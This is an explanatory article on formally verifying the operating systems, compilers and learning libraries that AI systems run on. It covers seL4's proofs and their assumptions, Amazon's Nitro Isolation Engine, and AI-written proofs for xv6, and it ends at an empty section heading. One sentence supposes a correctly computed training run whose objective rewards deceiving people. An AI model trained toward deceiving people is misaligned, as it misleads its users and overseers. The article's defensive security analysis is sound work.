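# Formal verification of the operating systems, compilers and learning libraries under AI systems

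## The software under an AI system and what a proof about it establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers meant it to do. The designers express this intent as a precise mathematical statement, called the formal specification. Someone then proves that the program meets it for every input and state the specification covers, and a computer checks the proof step by step. Researchers have done this for decades, mainly for software whose failures are serious, such as operating systems, compilers and cryptographic code.

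AI systems run on the same kind of software. A language model is a very large collection of numbers. Ordinary programs produce text from it by loading the numbers, multiplying them on graphics processors (GPUs) and passing on the results. An error in one of those programs can spoil the model's training, change its answers or let an intruder copy it.

Proofs about this software address whether the machine computes the function f that a trained network defines, or something slightly different. They differ from proofs about how f behaves. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example of such behaviour, called robustness. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if every x within a distance ε of x̂ gives an output within δ of f(x̂). Whether a network has that property depends on what it learned.

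### From a line of Python to the chip

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. In Python, one such step is `y = x @ W`. If x has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and W is a table of learned numbers with 4,096 rows, each number in y is a sum of 4,096 products.

The Python line does almost none of this arithmetic. It calls a learning library, PyTorch. PyTorch's own list of components describes it as a tensor library (a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions) with a system for automatic differentiation. The call passes into C++ code. Factory's *PyTorch overview*, a machine-generated guide to the source code, says that a dispatcher then selects the version of the operation that suits the hardware, and that version starts the computation. During training the library also records the step so that it can later work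 out how each number in W should change. A mistake in that bookkeeping might never cause a crash, and training would continue with the wrong corrections.

Running operations one at a time is inefficient because each result travels to memory and back. PyTorch can instead capture part of the model as a computation graph, whose nodes are tensor operations, and pass it to a compiler. The compiler might merge the multiplication with the addition that follows it or reorder some steps. It then generates code in a language such as Triton, which is designed for GPU programs, and further compilers turn that code into machine instructions. When a model is too big for one chip, other software splits W across many chips.

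The arithmetic itself runs in a GPU kernel, a small program that thousands of threads execute in parallel. Each group of threads computes one tile of y by copying the matching strips of x and W into fast memory and adding up the products piece by piece. For plain matrix multiplication, PyTorch often calls a kernel from the chip maker's library, and Nvidia does not publish the source code of its main library.

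Below this is the driver, which gives the GPU its commands and the memory addresses of x, W and y. The operating system kernel, usually Linux, controls which memory and devices each program can access. Once it has set up the memory and the command queue, most multiplications run without involving it. It can still affect all of them, because it runs with full privileges and can read or overwrite anything in main memory. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), the English version of a 2012 Japanese paper, compares security functions on a vulnerable operating system to castles on sand.

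### The size of Linux and PyTorch

The Linux source tree held 41.6 million lines in November 2026, just before the first test version of Linux 7.4, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. About 31.4 million were code and the rest were comments or blank lines. The total depends somewhat on the counting tool. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four tools on the same copy of an earlier version and got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million, mostly because one tool skips the files that describe particular hardware boards.

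No machine runs all of this code. Most of the growth comes from drivers, and many drivers load only when the matching hardware is present. AMD's graphics code alone comes to about 6.35 million lines by sk's count, close to a sixth of the tree. Much of that code consists of register definitions, which are long tables of hardware addresses, according to ETN's *Linux-ydin paisuu yli 41 miljoonaan riviin*. A proof for one server would therefore have to cover less than the raw total. But most of the drivers that do load share the kernel's privileges, so one bad write in a network driver can damage anything else in the kernel.

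PyTorch is smaller but still very large. OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, a comparison from the makers of a rival library, gives 834,319 lines of C and C++ for the native part of PyTorch 2.12.0, or 920,576 with the code for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. These counts exclude the Python layer and the tests. Factory puts the Python in the whole repository at roughly 570,000 lines. None of these figures includes the chip makers' closed libraries.

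The code also changes quickly, which may matter more for verification than its size. Phoronix counted 19,671 commits (separate changes) to Linux since version 7.3, the busiest such period on record. In Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, the project's leader, Linus Torvalds, attributes part of the rise to AI. A proof holds for one version of a program, so after each change somebody has to repair the proof or show that the change does not affect it.

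### What it means to verify a program

Developers normally gain confidence in such code by testing it. *VibeTensor* (2026) presents a PyTorch-style library that AI agents generated. The evidence that the library is correct consists of a C++ test suite, nearly 22,000 lines of Python tests, and a script confirming that the names a user would import match PyTorch's. The script can show that a function called `matmul` exists, and the tests that it gives the right answer on the inputs somebody chose. Testing every input is impractical even for a function of just two 32-bit numbers, which has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take over 580 years.

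A proof replaces the list of inputs with a formal specification. For the multiplication, the specification fits on one line: for every x with k columns and every W with k rows, the entry of y in row i and column j equals x[i,1]·W[1,j] + … + x[i,k]·W[k,j]. Multiplication is unusually easy to specify. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, a standard file format for exchanging neural networks, has no formal semantics. When they consulted its documentation in September 2024, convolution, a basic operation in image models, was described in a single sentence, and some operator descriptions referred the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details. A working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related systems. Until such work is done, anyone verifying a learning library must often first decide what it should compute, with the existing code as the only full description.

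A specification usually leaves the programmer some freedom. For example, a memory allocator's specification might require it to return some free block of the requested size. Code that always picks the one at the lowest address is a *refinement* of that specification, because the specification allows everything the code can do. Refinements can be stacked, so that the C code refines a detailed design, which in turn refines a short abstract description.

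Every such stack depends on something unproved. If the proof concerns C source code, the compiler, the model of the processor and the program that checks the proof all belong to the *trusted computing base*, the set of things that must be right for the proof to hold in practice. Hashimoto and colleagues trace the term to the US Defense Department's criteria for secure systems, where it named the components that enforce a system's security policy. Those criteria required the part that controls access to be small enough to examine completely, and Linux, at thirty-one million lines, is far larger than that.

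When there is no specification but two programs should agree, *equivalence checking* can be used to prove that they compute the same result for all inputs. For example, it can prove that multiplying a 32-bit whole number by 8 always gives the same bits as shifting it three places to the left. *Translation validation* applies this to a compiler, one output at a time. When the compiler merges two steps of a model's graph, a checker compares the new graph with the old one and rejects the new one if it cannot prove them equal. An accepted translation can then be trusted even if the compiler has bugs, provided the checker has none. However, the check has to run at every compilation, and it may reject a correct translation.

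### Proof assistants and SMT solvers

The cost of a proof depends largely on whether a person or a machine finds it. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a person writes the proof and a small core, the proof checker, accepts or rejects it. Hashimoto and colleagues compare three ways of verifying operating systems. They rate proof assistants "excellent" for the range of properties they can handle but only "fair" on cost, because people have to write the proofs. AI agents have since begun to write some of them. Safe programming languages, which rule out certain errors by construction, are rated fair on range and excellent on cost. Model checking, an automatic search through the states a program can reach, is rated good on both.

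An SMT solver needs far less guidance. It decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bit strings or arrays has a solution. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* how to use this for verification. The user combines a description of the program with the negation of the property and asks the solver for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

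A solver can check, without anyone writing a proof, whether (a + b)/2 always lies between a and b when both are unsigned 32-bit numbers. It refutes the claim with a counterexample such as a = b = 2,147,483,648. The sum is too big for 32 bits and wraps round to 0, so the "average" is 0. If the formula is changed to a + (b − a)/2, with a no larger than b, the solver reports that no counterexample exists, again without a written proof.

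Solvers handle a narrower range of claims than proof assistants do. A claim about matrices of every size needs an argument by induction, and solvers are poor at finding those, so in many tools a person supplies the key intermediate facts and the solver fills in the rest. Even when a claim is within a solver's range, the search can become impractically large. Dolcetti and colleagues report that such methods give exact answers about trained neural networks, but that even simple analyses can take anywhere from seconds to days. A proof assistant's user relies on its proof checker, whereas a solver's user relies on a large search program, unless the solver also produces a proof that a smaller program can check.

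### Crashes, wrong results and leaks

"Verified" can refer to several properties, and a proof of one may leave the others unproven. The weakest is the absence of crashes and memory errors. For a GPU kernel that computes `y = x @ W`, this includes never reading past the end of `W` and never writing outside `y`. A kernel that fills `y` with zeros also has this property, even though it doesn't compute the product.

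Functional correctness is the stronger requirement that y contain the product. It normally implies memory safety, because a program that overwrites memory it shouldn't has no predictable result. This holds only if the mathematical model of the program includes memory. A proof that treats matrices as pure mathematical objects can show that the formula is right even when the program uses a bad address.

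Isolation limits what programs can do to one another. Two customers may share a server, and neither should be able to read the other's prompts or weights. A multiplication routine can compute correct results for both and still leave old values in GPU memory, where the next program can read them. Isolation therefore depends mostly on the operating system kernel, the driver and the hardware. It was also among the first properties anyone proved about such code. Hashimoto and colleagues identify Kit as the first operating system kernel to have its program verified directly. Kit consisted of some 300 lines of machine language for an imaginary computer, and the proof covered the isolation of its tasks from one another.

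Memory safety is the easiest of these to obtain, because a language such as Rust enforces most of it at compile time. But much existing code is written in other languages. By sk's count, Linux 7.2 has 114,347 lines of Rust out of 30.5 million, less than half of one per cent. Nearly all the rest is C, which leaves memory safety to the programmer.

### The right program and the right copy

All of this concerns whether developers built the software as they intended. A data centre operator also needs to know whether the copy on a particular machine is the one those developers built. A proof applies to a particular text, often source code in a public repository, but the server runs a binary that came through a compiler, a package server and a network. An attacker could have changed it at any of those points, and the proof would still hold for the original text.

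Reproducible builds and attestation address the second question. A *reproducible build* produces the same program, bit for bit, from the same source and tools, so outsiders can build it themselves and compare the result with the distributed file. *Attestation* is a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded. Hashimoto and colleagues describe an early design from 2004, in which a security chip records measurements of the boot loader, then the operating system kernel, then the applications, so that trust in each stage depends on the stage before it. By 2007, another researcher had published attacks on schemes of this type.

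Attestation and proof cannot replace each other. Attestation can confirm that a server runs the published version of a driver, but that version may still have bugs. Even a flawless proof about an operating system kernel gives no protection on a machine where someone has installed a different kernel.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

The one-line specification of `x @ W` contains a gap. Its plus signs and multiplication signs denote operations on real numbers, and a GPU does not have real numbers. In 32-bit floating point each number keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring representable numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 has no representation and rounds to 100,000,000. Hence

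(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers in a different order. They are equal over the real numbers, and any proof assistant can verify this, but on the machine one gives 0 and the other gives 1. In shorter formats, adding 1 stops changing the result at much smaller numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, 256 + 1 gives 256.

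Fast software routinely reorders sums. Each entry of y is a sum of 4,096 products, which one GPU kernel may add in blocks of 32 and another in blocks of 64, and a compiler may regroup them again. Two such programs provably agree over the real numbers, but that theorem does not imply that their outputs agree on any actual chip. The differences are usually tiny, but the theorem does not bound them. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same mismatch in work on trained networks, where the verifier uses real arithmetic and the network runs in floating point.

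A proof over the real numbers still rules out common mistakes such as a swapped index or a missing term, because these change the function over the reals too. A stricter standard would require identical bits, but that would forbid most of the reordering that makes GPU code fast. Proofs that bound the rounding error fall between these two standards and take considerably more work.

### The research priorities of 2015

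The idea of building AI on verified foundations is older than today's language models. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) described it in AI Magazine, and a draft had circulated since January of that year. The article accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

In a few paragraphs on verification, in an article that also covers employment, law and weapons, Russell and colleagues write that it should be possible to "build AI systems on top of verified substrates". This is more modest than the call to rebuild AI on proved software that people sometimes cite the article for. They then make a bolder claim, that it should be possible to verify the designs of AI systems themselves. Their evidence is seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and a programme for high-assurance software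 at the US defence research agency DARPA. Their long-term priorities include research on verifiable low-level software and hardware, since it "can eliminate large classes of bugs". They suggest using hardened systems first in safety-critical applications, where the added cost makes sense. They do not estimate that cost or discuss compilers, learning libraries or GPUs.

Russell and colleagues also describe the form of a verification theorem: "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can mislead because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was a poor requirement. Their example of a poor requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. They discuss both failures under validity ("Did I build the right system?"), which they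 distinguish from verification, or proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?").

A correct learning library can train a harmful model. If the training data are biased or the objective rewards deceiving people, a verified PyTorch will still compute every update to the model's weights as specified, and those updates will train the model toward the bias or the deception.

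Russell and colleagues hope that even very large systems could have certain guarantees if researchers understood well how to extend properties from components to whole systems. That condition is hard to meet for `y = x @ W`. Suppose one team proves that a compiler's rewrites preserve the result over the real numbers, and another proves that a GPU kernel stays within a given rounding error in floating point. Even if both theorems are true, combining them requires a further proof, which neither team has given, of how much the compiler's reordering changes the floating-point result.

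## seL4, an operating system kernel proved correct by hand

Russell and colleagues argued in 2015 for building AI on verified software, citing as evidence seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that its designers kept out everything that could run as an ordinary program. It switches the processor between threads, keeps programs in separate areas of memory, passes messages between them and delivers interrupts from devices. File systems, network protocols and most device drivers run outside it, without its privileges. A faulty network driver can therefore usually damage only its own memory, unlike in Linux.

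The research group Trustworthy Systems proved the main theorem about seL4 in 2009, according to its summary *The seL4 verification project*. The theorem is that the kernel's C source code implements its specification. The group has since added theorems about security and the compiled program.

### How capabilities control access

A program on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a capability for that resource. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory, and lists what its holder may do with it. The kernel keeps the tokens in its own memory, and programs refer to them only by slot number, so programs cannot forge them.

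Suppose program A stores a customer's prompts in page P and holds a capability to read and write that page. For program B to read P, it must add the page to its own address space by giving the kernel the number of a slot that contains a capability for P. B has no such slot, so the kernel returns an error. If the two programs have a channel that permits it, A can send B a read-only copy of its capability, and B can then read the page but not change it.

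No administrator account overrides these checks. When the machine starts, one initial program receives capabilities for all the available resources and hands them out. All later access depends on how that program divides them.

### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each system call does, without giving algorithms. The executable specification below it fixes the data structures and the order of operations. The programmers first wrote this layer as a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation. The third description is the C code, and the fourth is the binary, the machine code that runs. *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013), a set of slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre where the project began, shows the tool used at each step.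 The proof assistant Isabelle handles the steps down to the C code, and a combination of Isabelle, SMT solvers and another proof assistant, HOL4, handles the step from C to the binary.

Each step is a refinement proof. It starts from a relation R that pairs an abstract state a with a more detailed state c describing the same situation. The proof then has to establish, for every operation:

if R(a, c) holds and the code can move from c to c′, then the specification allows some move from a to a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds.

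If this holds for each operation, it holds for any sequence of them, so the code can never reach a state that the specification rules out.

The scheduler decides which thread runs next. In a simplified example, threads T1 and T3 are runnable and T2 is waiting for a message. The abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any member of the set {T1, T3}. The C code keeps a queue, here [T3, T1], and takes the thread at its head, T3. The specification allows this choice because T3 is in the set.

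Proving this for all states requires showing that the head of the queue is always runnable. That requires the invariant that every thread in the queue is runnable. An invariant is a property that every operation preserves, so the proof also involves code far from the scheduler: any system call that makes a thread wait must also remove it from the queue. If a programmer had forgotten this in one place, T2 could reach the head, and the proof would fail at the operation that left it in the queue. In the C code, the queue is a chain of pointers in memory, so the proof must also show that following the pointers gives exactly the list in the design, with no loops and no pointer to a deleted thread.

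A kernel that always chose T3 and never ran T1 would also meet the requirement to pick "any runnable thread". Anyone who needs fair scheduling must prove it from a more detailed description. A scheduler could also meet the requirement by running T1 when a bit of a secret key is 0 and T3 when it is 1, but other programs could then learn the bit by watching which thread runs. Refinement alone does not preserve secrecy, so a confidentiality proof has to rule out such choices.

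The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. The later binary check removes this assumption by applying translation validation to the compiled kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR among the tools used and describes them as giving less assurance than Isabelle or HOL4. The check also restricts the compiler's optimisation settings, and an older page from Trustworthy Systems says it works at moderate levels.

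### Integrity and confidentiality

Proving that a kernel matches its specification does little good if the specification allows one program to overwrite another. The team therefore proved security theorems about the specification and then proved that they also hold for the code.

The integrity theorem concerns changes to data. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) explains in ordinary terms that a program cannot write to memory without a write capability for it, and that the kernel will not write there for the program either. The guarantee about the kernel matters because the kernel can write anywhere, so an attacker who cannot reach a page directly might try to trick the kernel into changing it.

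Confidentiality is harder to state because reading data does not change it. The usual approach compares two imaginary runs of the machine that start in the same state, except that program A's secret prompt is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. If program B has no authorised way to learn about A, everything B can observe must be the same in both runs. This property is called noninterference. The seL4 version applies only between domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs in turn on a fixed schedule.

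Both theorems depend on how the initial program distributed the capabilities. If it gave B write access to A's memory, B can corrupt A and both theorems still hold. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a partial remedy, in which developers write the intended distribution in a small language and a verified program sets up the system to match it. The page also lists another property, availability, which means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources.

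The confidentiality theorem initially applied only if direct memory access by devices was off and the kernel did not deliver device interrupts, according to slides by NICTA (2013). A GPU driver normally uses both features.

### Which processors have which proofs

No processor has every proof and every feature. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements.

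| Processor and test board | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code | Floating point | Can host a guest such as Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 32-bit Arm (i.MX8MM) | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 32-bit Arm (Tegra TK1, Odroid XU4) | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
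| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The RISC-V entry for the binary is less clear than the table suggests. Trustworthy Systems and the announcement *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V* both report a binary proof, but the foundation's list of configurations mentions one only for the Sabre Lite board. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm are recent. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, has added a proof of confidentiality to the earlier proof of integrity.

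For AI, the x86 row is the most discouraging, because many GPU servers use x86 processors. The only proof for x86 shows that the C code matches the specification, and it leaves out the fast path, a shortcut for the most common kind of message. Support for guest operating systems on x86 is also unproved, and developers have found bugs in it. The 64-bit Arm row looks better. The Arm test board has an Nvidia GPU, but no theorem covers it.

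These proofs all cover a single processor core, but the processor in an AI server typically has dozens. seL4 can run on several cores, but that version is unverified. In slides from 2024, the seL4 Foundation described a plan to verify seL4 on several cores by using a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. This design avoids most of the difficulty of proving code correct when several cores change the same data at once.

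### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of the assumptions behind the proofs. On 32-bit Arm, about 340 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, have no proof, and the amount on other processors is similar. About 1,200 lines of boot code also have no proof, so the theorems apply only once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent starting state. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification, but the current proofs don't include it.

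The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, including the caches and the translation lookaside buffer, which stores recent address translations. The kernel must manage both correctly through that unproved assembly. The assumption about virtual memory is more delicate, because the kernel accesses memory through address tables that it can change. The team proved conditions under which this is harmless, but no machine checked that its list of conditions was complete, and the foundation says readers "have to trust us" on this point.

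For AI, the most important assumption in the proofs concerns direct memory access (DMA). DMA lets a GPU or network card read and write main memory without going through the processor, so the processor's address tables do not restrain the device. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or do no harm. Many servers have a hardware unit called an IOMMU. Hashimoto and colleagues explain in their survey that it translates the addresses a device uses and can therefore restrict the device's access to memory. None of the verified configurations accounts for the IOMMU.

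The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. If two programs share a cache, one can infer which addresses the other has used by timing its own memory accesses. Time protection is a remedy that clears this leftover state between domains and makes each switch take a fixed time. Sison (2026) recounts an earlier study which found that the x86 and Arm processors it examined had no instruction to clear many of these internal stores, so software could not close some of the channels. His group is adding time protection to the seL4 proofs. This requires new theorems because refinement compares results, not the addresses a program touches. C code could read an extra address, discard the value and still refine its design. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) addresses this step between the Haskell-level design and the C code.

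The foundation reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, through more than 15 years of tests and deployment. Over the same period, developers found defects in the multicore version and in the x86 support for guest systems. Even in verified configurations, they found small defects in all three classes of unproved material: boot code, hardware assumptions and compiler assumptions. This is the developers' own account, and "defect" here means a departure from the specification. Mistakes in the specification itself would not count, which is one reason they still run hundreds of tests for every change. Still, the reported bugs were in the parts the proofs don't cover, and I would expect the same of any system built this way.

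### The cost of writing and maintaining the proof

Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal methods to testing, uses seL4 to illustrate why proofs have been hard to scale. The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C. Its refinement proofs took about 165,000 lines of Isabelle. Including libraries and generated proofs, the total was about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C.

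Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the original seL4 proof effort at about 20 person-years, while Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, give roughly 11 for functional correctness. The larger figure probably includes the proof tools and libraries that the team had to build first. At either rate per line, proving the code in the Linux source tree would take tens of thousands of person-years. The comparison is crude, because no machine runs all of that code, and nobody wrote Linux with proof in mind, which would make each line harder to prove.

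Changing the kernel also takes a lot of verification work. The team later added reply capabilities, which let a program answer whoever called it, and Donaldson reports that re-verifying the kernel took around a person-year. He relates this to a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason to think that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original. On seL4 it was clearly easier, since the original verification took eleven person-years or more. But that was one feature in a small kernel, whereas Linux took in nearly 20,000 commits in a single release cycle.

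The effort may also grow faster than the size of the task. Donaldson cites a study of the seL4 proofs and other large Isabelle developments, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. A statement twice as large would then need a proof about four times as long. Doubling a program does not always quadruple the work, because engineers can divide a program into parts and prove a small statement about each, but operating system kernels are hard to divide this way. In the scheduler example, one fact about a queue depended on every system call that can make a thread wait.

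One way to reduce the labour is to design the kernel so that an automatic solver can verify it. Nelson and colleagues did this with Hyperkernel, based on the teaching system xv6. They checked 50 system calls and other entry points with Z3 in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine. To make this possible, they changed the kernel's interface so that no operation needs a loop without a small fixed limit. For example, the standard Unix call that duplicates a reference to an open file must return the lowest unused number, so the kernel may have to search a whole table. In Hyperkernel, the program supplies a number and the kernel only checks whether it is free. Such changes reduce compatibility, and Nelson and colleagues doubt that the approach would scale to an existing kernel. Hyperkernel also runs on only one core, and its startup code is unproved.

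Language models may reduce the effort needed for proofs like seL4's without such a redesign. Zhang and colleagues report that a small model proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems.

### What isolation remains under an AI workload

PyTorch and the GPU drivers it needs run on Linux, so a realistic design would use seL4 as a hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual machines, and run Linux in one of them. A small program outside that virtual machine could hold the key that decrypts the model's weights.

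If an attacker takes over Linux, the seL4 proof protects nothing inside the guest. The attacker can read the prompts and any decrypted weights in the guest's memory, and can change the result of `y = x @ W`. But on a verified 64-bit Arm configuration with correctly distributed capabilities, the attacker cannot overwrite the kernel or the key program, or read the key through any channel the proof covers. However, if Linux is allowed to request decryption, the attacker can make the same requests, and the key program will answer them.

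An ordinary driver that fails does similarly limited damage if it runs as a separate program and its device has no DMA. Other programs lose the device, but their memory stays intact. However, the foundation notes that on some processors a driver may halt the whole machine by writing to a read-only hardware register, so the driver needs either a proof or a verified component that checks its accesses.

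A GPU undermines the argument more seriously because it relies on DMA to move data. An attacker who controls the GPU's driver could make the device copy data over the kernel itself. The integrity theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that machine because its assumption about devices would not hold. The foundation says drivers for such devices "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to carry over. Verifying the driver for a data centre GPU is not realistic in the near term, since AMD's graphics code in Linux runs to millions of lines, including its long register tables. An IOMMU could block the copy, but the operator would then depend on unproved code to set it up.

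seL4 does not manage the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights and prompts during most of the computation. If two customers share one GPU, its driver, internal software and hardware have to keep the customers' data apart. A verified kernel is therefore most useful for the parts of an AI system that can stay off the GPU, such as key storage or a program that controls what leaves the machine.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

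Amazon has a similar kind of proof for software in its commercial cloud. Its Nitro Isolation Engine separates different customers' virtual machines on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own Arm processor. Mulligan (2025) announced the engine to researchers in December 2025 in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and it became generally available in 2026. InfoQ (2026) repeats a report that these servers are the first in a major public cloud whose hypervisor isolation is formally verified.

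Amazon moved the code that enforces isolation between virtual machines out of its existing hypervisor and into a new, smaller component written in Rust, called the isolation engine. It did this rather than verify the existing hypervisor, which also handles drivers and business logic and was not designed for proof, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send each access request to the engine, which checks it. The engine also controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's addresses into physical memory addresses.

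The proof uses Isabelle/HOL, the same proof assistant as seL4. The proof grew from about 260,000 lines in Mulligan's announcement to 330,000 at the launch. The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust, which they call μRust, and defined its meaning precisely in Isabelle. They then specified each operation by the conditions that must hold before and after it. In one example from Amazon Science, a virtual processor sends the engine a request to turn it on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the engine has to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. The proof also shows that each verified operation finishes and causes no memory errors.

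Amazon's security theorems resemble seL4's. An operation that affects one virtual machine must not change another's private state, and an observer must not be able to learn that state except through information flows the designers permitted. Unlike the seL4 proofs, Amazon's work addresses code that runs on many cores (Graviton5 has 192). Mulligan reports separate proofs, in other tools, of the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores.

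The guarantee is narrower than seL4's in other respects. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists the Rust compiler among the assumptions, whereas seL4's compiled binary has been checked for some processors. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but a 2026 conference abstract by Becker, Chong and colleagues on the Amazon team lists only power management, the core calls for managing virtual machines, some utility calls and part of the handling of aborts (errors such as a failed memory access). Outsiders cannot easily check the result yet, because Amazon has released its general proof library but, according to Saidi, only plans to give independent reviewers access to the engine's source code and proofs.

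None of these Amazon documents names a server with AI accelerators that uses the engine. Saidi says it is on all Graviton5 servers, but the first of these, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose machines, and the early users InfoQ mentions run databases and monitoring software on them. In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) has a slide about preventing Amazon's own staff from logging in to servers or reading customers' memory. There Wilson says that confidentiality holds "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design", and cites hardware separation, contracts and the absence of login tools. The talk's slide on the Isolation Engine's proofs does not mention accelerators.

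Extending the engine to GPU servers would require further verification. Accelerators usually connect to a server through PCI Express, and Becker and colleagues list PCI device management among the functions their proof does not yet cover.

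## xv6 and Signal's library, with proofs written by AI agents

People wrote the seL4 proofs by hand, and the first one took at least eleven person-years. AI agents wrote most of the proofs for another operating system kernel, xv6, and the whole project took 102 days. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they directed the agents and what the finished theorem covers.

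xv6 is a small Unix-like system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, fewer than seL4's, but it does more of the work itself. The file system and disk driver are inside it, it runs on eight cores, and interrupts can arrive while kernel code is running. The seL4 proofs cover only one core. Unlike the Hyperkernel team, who changed xv6's interface to suit an automatic solver, Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept its design. Apart from fixing bugs, they made only minor changes, such as disabling some unsafe code that students use for debugging.

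The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, including proofs about a few ordinary programs that run on the kernel. That is roughly 240 lines per line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. Rocq's proof checker checks these lines, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect them, but they did have to decide what the theorem should state.

### What the theorem allows on the console

The main theorem concerns only what someone outside the machine can observe, namely the power going on or off and the characters that pass through the console (a text connection to the user's keyboard and screen). It defines which sequences of these events are legal and states that the machine can produce no others. After the user types `echo hello world`, the only legal output is `hello world` or one of the errors on a fixed list. For example, if the machine runs out of memory, the shell may report that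 it could not start `echo`.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich illustrate the theorem with sample sessions like these:

| What the user does | Output the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| Types `echo foo` | `foo`, or a listed error such as `exec echo failed` |
| Types `echo again > f`, restarts the machine and searches file f for the letter "a" | `again`, or a listed error |
| Types `seccomp xx`, which runs an unverified program xx in a sandbox | Anything until the power goes off, then normal behaviour |
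| Types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell | Anything, even after a restart |

The sandboxed program can still write to the console, so it could print a fake prompt. Overwriting the shell is worse because the damage stays on the disk. Even if the shell is overwritten, the theorem guarantees that no program can corrupt the kernel and that the file system stays consistent if the power fails.

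This statement is short but covers a lot of code. For `hello world` to appear, the first program, `init`, has to start the shell, which has to read the command and start `echo`. The kernel has to load each program from disk, give it the right memory and pass its output to the console, possibly while another core does something else. The proof has to rule out mistakes in all of these steps, since any mistake could put the wrong characters on the screen.

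### A model of the whole computer

The theorem needs a precise description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the official model of RISC-V processors, written in a language called Sail. The model describes the steps within each instruction, such as translating an address, fetching the bytes, decoding them and checking for interrupts. They added memory shared by eight cores, two serial ports, an interrupt controller, a disk and power failures that can happen at any step.

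A core can hold its recent writes to shared memory in a private buffer, so other cores may see old values for a while. The model therefore keeps a log of every write instead of one value per address. If an address contains 0 and core 1 writes 5 there, core 2 may read either 0 or 5, but once it has read 5, it cannot go back to reading 0. The theorem doesn't cover chips that reorder writes more freely than this model does, though the RISC-V standard permits them.

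The disk controller in the model uses DMA, which the seL4 proofs assume to be absent or harmless. This proof covers the disk's driver and models the disk as another component that can write to memory. When the driver sends a command, it gives up its right to use the buffer until the disk has finished. This removes the DMA assumption for one simple disk, provided the disk behaves as the model describes. A GPU would need its own model and a proof about a far larger driver.

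If the real hardware can do something the model forbids, the theorem may not hold on that hardware. To look for such cases, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on a RISC-V circuit board, on a simulated processor design and on QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer. Each test saved its results in a 4-kilobyte page of memory, and the researchers then proved in Rocq that the model allowed those results. The tests can catch only behaviour that occurs during a run, and those for the disk and the serial ports ran only on QEMU. The project also found one bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates Sail into Lean.

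### Proving the compiled file

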